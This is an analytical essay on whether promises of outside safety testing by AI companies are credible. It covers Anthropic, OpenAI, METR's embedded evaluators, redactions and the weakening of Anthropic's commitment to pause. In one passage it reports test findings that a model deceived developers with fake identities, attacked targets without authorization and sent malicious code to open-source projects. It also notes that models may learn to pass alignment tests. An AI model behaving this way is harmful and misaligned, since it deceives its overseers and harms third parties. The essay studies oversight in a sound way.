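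Past sacrifices may reveal little about later conduct. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models at the frontier. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had softened its central safety policy. The company had previously paused development of potentially dangerous models, but under the new policy it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Competitors would then set Anthropic's standard, the reverse of what Amodei describes.

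Anthropic has not slowed down since, either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put its pace of development in November at twice that of the previous year. Amodei can answer that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is ahead of them. But a company that cared only about winning would go just as fast, so outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's speed which kind of company it is.

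### Cheap talk that buys goodwill

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators even if no other company did. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied within days. Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

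Karpf (2026) made the point more broadly in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". This is close to Kydland and Prescott's problem of the sincere promise, and if Karpf is right, evidence of Amodei's sincerity does not help.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, under threat of enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the equally skilled employees at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf expects the result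 to look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, than like bank supervision.

A company can also influence what outsiders examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that readers of a test report often cannot tell what conditions the testers worked under, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. They want auditors to choose their own measures rather than confirm that the company passed the ones it picked. Brundage had earlier raised the possibility that a company might deceptively choose which model to show its auditors. Testers could make such tactics harder by refusing any job whose scope the company had restricted without saying so publicly.

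The value of a testing promise also depends on which risks the tests cover. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who says that Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much on future catastrophes since its first version. She thinks it neglects harm from current chatbots, including harm from ordinary errors, and says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. A company with such a policy could pass every outside test it had promised and still be careless about most of what its customers encounter. This objection is weaker if the company states that its promise covers only catastrophic risks.

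David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026, also distrusts the companies' proposals, but whereas Karpf wants the government to do more, Sacks thinks the companies are asking it for too much. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to Amodei and Altman. He said that their companies are the frontier and can simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. He objected to what he thought they wanted in return for restraint. He told them to stop seeking relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for a government approval process that would replace product liability. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and he questioned whether METR was independent.

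On this reading, companies lose nothing by talking about slowing down, and the talk might win them protection from both competition and lawsuits. If a company is already free to do what it recommends but doesn't do it, its audience has good reason to doubt the recommendation.

That inference is weaker than it looks. A company may be free to slow down, but if its competitors do not, it loses customers and investors and the dangerous model arrives anyway. A sincere company might therefore want an agreement before it slows down. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it is awkward for Sacks to recommend one while refusing the waiver. His argument also does not apply to embedded evaluators, because Anthropic committed to them without waiting for a waiver or for anyone else to join.

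Karpf's case is harder to answer, but cheap talk is by definition free, and some of what Anthropic has done was not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls some of the company's actions "deeply disappointing" but credits it with bold stands, some at substantial cost. Anthropic also let METR assess how much AI was accelerating its research. A company that wanted only goodwill could have picked a less awkward subject, since Anthropic was publicly asking everyone to go slower.

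Anyone who suspects that companies make promises to ward off regulation also has to explain why Anthropic asks for more of it. Karpf says Anthropic asks only for rules that give it an advantage, such as making its competitors adopt the testing it already does. He may be right, but then the disagreement is about which law to pass. His comparison with banks likewise shows only that evaluators inside a company need government backing, not that they are useless.

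### Credible once someone else can enforce it

Anthropic used to support laws that mainly required transparency, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why he now wanted laws to require more. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody could be sure what form the worst risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Mythos convinced him that the dangers had arrived. He proposed that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

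Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: attacks on computer systems, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, which would be a binding delay. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, an arrangement called "regulatory markets".

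The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay. The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The framework includes civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. It would also set up a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to prevent companies from "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one.

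Evaluator shopping weakens a signal in the same way as shallow access does. In the worked example, a careless company would expect a promise with a certain delay to cost it 125 if the evaluator reported a serious problem 60 percent of the time, but only 25 if the company found a lenient evaluator that reported one 10 percent of the time.

Assigning evaluators at random would help, but it might not be enough. If half of them are lenient, the average chance of finding a problem at a careless company is 35 percent, and the company expects to lose 75 by making the promise. That is less than the 100 it gains from a reputation for care, so it still benefits from imitating the careful companies. The expected loss exceeds 100 only if the company has more than a 75 percent chance of getting a strict evaluator. Random assignment would therefore work only if the ratings kept most of the lenient evaluators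 out of the pool.

To oversee the evaluators, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, to slow the revolving door that worries Karpf. Brundage would also reward whistleblowers who report false safety claims, modeled on the rewards American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. An insider who expected a reward might report that a company had shown its auditors the wrong model when the auditors had not noticed.

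Amodei sees no conflict between enforcement and the race to the top. His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He says the voluntary steps Anthropic has already taken demonstrate its belief in these principles, and he hopes to formalize them over time. The same promise therefore puts pressure on competitors now and shows legislators that at least one company can operate under the rule.

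The theory partly supports this combination. A law that made every delay certain would cost careless companies more than careful ones, so a careful company has more reason to lobby for it. Once such a law passed, every company would have to test, so testing would no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Customers and regulators would have to look at the results instead.

However, support for a law is an imperfect signal, because a company may also want to burden its competitors. Anthropic already has in place much of the testing that its proposals would require, so other companies might have to spend more to comply. The thresholds in its framework would exempt small developers, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wants to shut out newcomers, but not against the suspicion that it wants to slow down OpenAI.

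Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a government that can block a model might do so to favor its political friends. He would limit the power to block models to the four named risks and add safeguards against favoritism. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act, by which time AI may have changed beyond recognition. A voluntary promise can start at once, and Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms on access and disclosure can become "soft law" that shapes what later rules can realistically demand. But that influence could be harmful if legislators come to treat a weak promise as the normal standard.

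Sacks in effect proposes a different enforcer, the courts. Under product liability, a court can make a company pay for the harm its product does, whatever the company promised and whoever tested the product, and no agency has to approve the product first. But courts usually act after the harm. A company that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe has little more to fear from a judgment of a trillion dollars than from one of a hundred billion, so liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes than against smaller harms.

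Another problem is that companies help write the laws meant to bind them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework held that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict. By October, a draft bill from Anthropic had leaked. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Given how much state law it would have overridden, he did not find it clearly better than passing nothing. If he is right, the draft did not clearly meet the condition Anthropic had set in June. A company's offer to accept enforcement is itself a promise, which the company can still revise before the law passes.

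These views differ on five points. The first is whether outsiders can check that a company has kept its promise. The second is whether a bad test result delays anything, since both Amodei's race to the top and his proposed law need testing to have consequences. The third is how much a company suffers for breaking its promise, which Karpf thinks is very little without a government penalty. The fourth is whether voluntary promises distinguish careful firms from careless ones, a question on which the record of other industries offers evidence. The fifth is whether rivals have a reason to match a promise in full, when a cheaper imitation might attract the same recruits and customers.

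## Whether outsiders can check the promise: named evaluators, access and published findings

Outsiders cannot penalize a company for ignoring a bad test result they never learn about. In the worked example, v is the chance that a bad result has its promised consequence, and careless companies start to imitate careful ones once v falls below about 0.79. A company can keep v high by naming its evaluator, giving it enough access to find problems, and letting it publish without the company's approval.

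### What each feature adds

A company that has not named its evaluator may be able to skip tests unnoticed. Suppose a careless company would hold a model back after 90 percent of bad results. The promise would cost it 5 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 200 = 113, more than the 100 it gains from a reputation for care, so it would not make the promise. If it could skip half the tests, the cost would fall to 56.50 and it would make the promise. A named evaluator can prevent this if its contract lets it say whether it tested a model.

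Naming the evaluator in advance also makes it harder for a company to withdraw quietly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The pilot's terms let a company leave without public notice. That may have made it easier to recruit four competitors, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

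Better access raises q, the chance that a test finds a serious problem, which makes the promise costlier for careless companies, just as a higher v does. It also makes a clean result more informative. Suppose every company makes the promise, so outsiders start by giving each one a 50 percent chance of being careful. If testers find a serious problem at 10 percent of careful companies and 60 percent of careless ones, a clean result raises that chance to 69 percent. If poor access lets testers find only a sixth as many problems, a clean result raises it to just 52 percent.

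METR has had very different amounts of access at Anthropic. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks. METR had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for an evaluation it published in September 2026. It relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

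A third project was much more thorough. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also read the private version of a risk report that the company had published in August.

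*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic described the speedup that AI gave its research as large but less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

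METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Testing a finished model could not have shown METR how Anthropic's private account differed from its public one.

The evaluator's right to publish matters because a company is more likely to act on bad results that become public. Suppose a company would hold a model back after 90 percent of public bad results but only 20 percent of private ones. If the evaluator always publishes, v is 0.9. If the company decides what to publish and withholds three out of four bad results, v falls to 0.375. At that value in the worked example, every company makes the promise, so outsiders learn nothing from it.

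In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without the review, Anthropic could have kept these flaws quiet. METR still accepted the conclusion, based on other evidence.

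METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original and another of the expected changes, and advised readers to start with the first. If Anthropic had controlled publication, it could have corrected the report without the public learning of the problems.

The same two organizations have also worked on less independent terms. For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted the summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent companies the draft as notice and did not ask for their approval. METR's notes on its terms are useful because a reader who knows only that "METR tested the model" doesn't know who approved the final text.

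### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 18, 2026 sets out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Besides calling for limits on ownership, payment and redaction, the signatories asked companies to embed several organizations with different expertise and to leave them free to say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.

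The signatories also wanted evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board without going through its managers. They asked companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, which can prevent a named evaluator from confirming even basic facts about its work. To protect evaluators from retaliation, they asked for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

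Several signatories work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in companies using more evaluators and treating them better. The list may therefore be too generous to evaluators, but most of its conditions would be just as useful to a reader who distrusted evaluators.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as one example of how to turn such conditions into agreed terms, and lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the standard's early uses. That report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If such statements were standard practice, readers would notice when one was missing. The signatories thought that embedded evaluation needed far more work and should complement broader transparency.

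### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators but mentioned METR only as an example of a possible evaluator. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture later that month. In October, it added METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and reported early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It also said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

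Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the team could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company gave them hardware and office space. This comes close to the Forum's standard for access, which is the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments.

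Accenture fits the Forum's conditions less well. The first condition rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that no customer had a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it announced the partnership, saying that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Constantin reports that it would prefer the money to come from pooled or government sources. Such openness helps readers allow for a conflict of interest, but Accenture still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

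OpenAI's promise was more detailed at first. On September 12, Altman said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training and before launch. According to Constantin, this announcement named no partner and set no access terms, and OpenAI said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work. OpenAI was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

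OpenAI was more specific about what it wanted assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document, published the same day, with four areas for assessment and seven principles. The first area is the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would ask whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether the training methods reward deception. To test safeguards, they would get "grey box" access, which generally means seeing more of a system than an ordinary user does but not everything.

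Under OpenAI's principles, companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. Delay is sensible for some findings, such as a way around a model's safeguards, which would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. There is less reason to delay a finding that a company broke its own rules, since outsiders can't exploit it. Without a deadline, a company could postpone publication for as long as it said it was working on a fix. Security researchers often give software makers a fixed period, such as 90 days, and publish when it ends.

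| Term | Evaluator Forum's conditions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | several independent organizations | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | no partner named at first; talks with METR and Redwood |
| Access | like that of highly privileged employees | for METR, close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | "grey box" for testing safeguards; office access possible for the most sensitive work |
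| When | continuing, with no minimum time | continuing; METR's access announced in October 2026 | during training and before launch; no start date at first |
| Who decides what is published | the evaluator, with redactions limited in time and purpose | METR, although Anthropic could redact non-public information from its November assessment | assessors, after time for fixes; the company may request redactions |
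| After a bad result | evaluators can go straight to the board | evaluators can report incidents | the company gets time to fix the problem |

Anthropic's promise became easier to check over the following month. By mid-October, anyone could ask three organizations whether they were working with the company. Altman's original terms for OpenAI were just as easy to check, since an evaluator could confirm having a badge. Within ten days, however, a later announcement made OpenAI's promise harder to check by replacing those terms with something that might happen.

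OpenAI's document does have one advantage. When a company writes down what it believes about a model's safety, including the conditions and limits of each claim, evaluators can test those claims. Evaluators who have access but no such list must first work out what the company is claiming.

### What the companies and evaluators have done since

On October 22, METR published findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's internal oversight of its AI systems, according to METR's *Updates*. The publication showed that OpenAI had let in evaluators who could embarrass it and were willing to publish what they found, but it did not show that OpenAI had given METR the continuing access Altman had promised.

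By then, communication with METR had become part of a dispute over OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information it meant.

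The researchers gave a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR and gave him no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

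Both accounts may be partly right. A company that shares confidential material with outsiders needs rules about who may pass on what, and an employee can break those rules while doing useful safety work. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge the dispute, and OpenAI has not published enough for that.

The dispute matters for outside testing even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators learn much from talking with staff, and employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

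The Forum's conditions include candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but the condition on retaliation protects evaluators and does not mention the employees who talk to them. A company could agree with the evaluator on a written policy for what employees may share and how they can check before sharing it. The policy would also protect the company by making a real breach easier to prove.

### Can an evaluator be independent of a company that can end its access?

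Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and too many ties to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. His most important point is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

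METR is fairly independent of AI companies financially. It reports that it has not accepted funding from them and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies, although it uses significant free tokens for running the companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money from other sources, it can risk losing a company's goodwill more easily than Accenture can. An experiment with factory auditors in India suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report.

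Outside funding does not give METR access, however, so it still depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The size of the team is also a concern, since two and a half full-time people cannot follow everything a company with thousands of employees does. Using several evaluators would help with the workload and make each less afraid of losing access, because a company that dismissed one for a harsh report would have to explain why while the others still had access.

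METR's published record is better than one would expect from Gyges' argument. It has criticized Anthropic's reasoning, questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and reported weaknesses at OpenAI. But in its May and November reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk was low. Although parts of those reviews were embarrassing, they gave Anthropic no reason to withhold a model. METR's independence would face a harder test if, just before a profitable launch, it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

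### Redactions and weak evidence

A company can withhold important evidence without vetoing an evaluator's conclusions. In the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That motive is plausible because Anthropic was calling for slower progress, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

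METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This deals with one obstacle to unraveling, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. The other obstacle remains because companies have honest reasons to keep commercial secrets, so readers cannot treat a redaction as a sign of bad news.

The missing evidence matters more when the conclusion depends on judgment. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and one of the main measurements ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because that evidence was redacted, outside experts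 who disagreed with METR's reading had little evidence to test it against.

Cotra (2026) had explained the difficulty six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that other scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust an evaluator's judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, others can see which of them are competent, and a company gains less by shopping for a friendly one, even without a government body to accredit evaluators.

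Some investigations have come closer to Cotra's standard. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees, one of them Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. Cotra thinks a careful reader can now interpret the incident about as well as she can.

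This does not prove that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic, because OpenAI had less to protect. Competitors could learn less from an account of a break-in than from details of how a company speeds up its research. For commercially sensitive subjects, a second evaluator could read the full report and say whether it agreed. The Forum's time limit on redactions would also let outsiders check the conclusions once the secrets had lost their value.

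Even an evaluator who sees everything may not be able to say whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports many open questions about the state of the science. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Companies' claims about such risks are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

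If that is right, a company could keep every promise about access and still get clean results that mean little. Cotra proposes that evaluators spend less time certifying claims and more time producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about a risk and looking for ways to test them. OpenAI's plan for safety cases could help too, if the company makes its claims precise enough to test.

Evaluators can also check simpler matters that do not depend on an advanced science of AI risk, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, counted its survey answers correctly, and told the public what it told its own staff. METR found such problems in both of its reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research. Outsiders can learn little from these problems about whether a model will cause a catastrophe, but they can learn a good deal about how careful the company is, which is what they hope to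 infer from a promise of testing.

### The record that would settle the question

Readers cannot tell from a few published reports how often companies withhold bad results, because the withheld results are missing. For a more complete record, the company would name the evaluator and the model before testing starts. The evaluator would later publish the dates of its access, anything the company refused to show it, the date it reported each serious problem, and a description of what the company removed from the report. It would also say when an arrangement ended and who ended it.

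With such a record for several companies over a few years, outsiders could check whether evaluators who published harsh findings lost access more often than those who published mild ones. If they did, Gyges' objection would be hard to answer. After an incident, outsiders could also check whether earlier evaluations had missed the problem that caused it. If evaluators with full access had repeatedly missed such problems, access would be worth less than the companies suggest.

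Suppose an evaluator told a company that an important new model was too dangerous to release, published that conclusion against the company's wishes, and was still working with the company when the next model arrived. Outsiders could learn more from that one case than from many routine reports, because a careless company would find it very hard to imitate.

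## Whether a bad result delays anything

After an evaluator reports a serious problem, the company usually still decides whether to launch the model. In the worked example, only a delay after a bad result distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

The length of the delay also has to depend on what the testers find. A fixed six-week wait before every launch would cost a careless company about as much as a careful one, but a company that promises to fix every serious problem before launch waits longer if its models have more of them. Suppose each problem takes a month to fix, and each month costs 50 in lost sales and customers lost to competitors. A careful company that expects 0.4 problems per model would expect to lose 20, and a careless one that expects 2.4 would expect to lose 120. If the promise earned a reputation worth 100, only the careful company would make it.

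These losses also make the promise hard to believe. A company is most tempted to waive its rule when a competitor is about to release a similar model, because by waiting it would lose its position as well as sales. By then it has already had much of the benefit of promising, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described. If outsiders expect the company to wait only when no competitor is close, and a competitor is close half the time, then v is 0.5 and only 65 percent of the companies making the promise are careful.

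### Four strengths of promise

Promises of outside testing differ in what has to happen before a launch.

| What the company promises | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Testing at some time | Launch before the test begins |
| Testing before release | Launch before the testers have written their report |
| Release only after the report | Launch despite a bad report |
| Release only with an outsider's consent | Fix the problem and ask again |

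A company must delay a launch after a bad result only if it needs an outsider's consent to go ahead. If it only has to wait for the report, it can still ignore the findings, but its managers will know about them when they launch the model, and so will customers if the testers are free to publish.

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows why it matters whether a company waits for the outside tester's report. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, with wider access to follow within days, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). On September 28, Britain's AISI published the results of simulations in which the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to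 open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behavior concerning because it also attacked targets that it had said were real. AISI may have told OpenAI about these findings privately before then, but the public could not read them until 25 days after the first release.

### What the companies' own rules require

Most safety frameworks contain what a September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares conditions for halting deployment and development, among other features. A company that makes such a commitment does promise a delay, but it may still be the one to decide whether the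 model is dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. The chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on development and deployment. When there is an outside review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to its board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The timetable does not require Anthropic to delay a launch until they comment. Anthropic says it will work toward finishing the outside review before the board's own.

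The policy requires outside review in only two cases. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to Anthropic's board, asks for it. The other is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. The policy therefore promises only that some models will be tested at some time. METR's reviews in 2026 went beyond this minimum.

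If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies already pose, the policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring an outsider's consent. The trustees are not Anthropic's managers, but they are part of its governance and do not test models themselves.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability, according to The Decoder. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management decides. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much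 of a commitment". In September 2026, OpenAI separately promised outside assessment during training and before launch, which amounts to testing before release.

The Carnegie primer also quotes Google DeepMind's 2024 framework. If a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Google could therefore keep its word by adding protocols, without delaying anything. Google would also decide case by case which safeguards a dangerous capability required. The pledge gave outsiders no power over a launch, so as a promise of outside testing it ranked no higher than a promise to test at some time.

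### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition for outsiders, since they would learn that the old promise no longer held.

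Anthropic's clauses start from the opposite direction, by listing when competition would not excuse it from delaying:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
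- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the case where a careless competitor is just behind Anthropic, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by waiting. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the list does not cover.

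Even in the cases Anthropic's commitment covers, much depends on whether the company judges a model to be highly capable. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which put the company near that threshold, although the estimate concerned only well-specified tasks. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* is a scenario on the forum LessWrong in which the company delays a dangerous model while it has a two-month lead. The delay costs Anthropic perhaps $2 billion a day in valuation, and the company probably tries the cheapest fixes before it stops any training.

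A clause about competitors weakens a promise because a company can use it without breaking its word, and so avoid much of the penalty for a broken promise. But including the clause may also be more honest if the company would not have waited while a careless competitor overtook it. In that case, the clause only puts in writing what well-informed outsiders already expected.

### How Anthropic's commitment to pause changed

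Anthropic's first policy was much firmer. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it stated that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its safety procedures. The policy has since gone through eight revisions, and these versions bear most on the pause:

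| Version | What happened to the commitment |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It kept the commitment, but replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It kept the commitment, but the next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |
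| 3.0, February 2026 | It dropped the unconditional commitment and adopted the clauses about competitors. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It added that it might consider pausing in other cases. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It revised the threshold for automated research, so that AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not cross it. |

Until 2026, revisions to Anthropic's policy mostly changed how the company would judge danger and safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest requirements into the second group.

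Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point more bluntly, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors.

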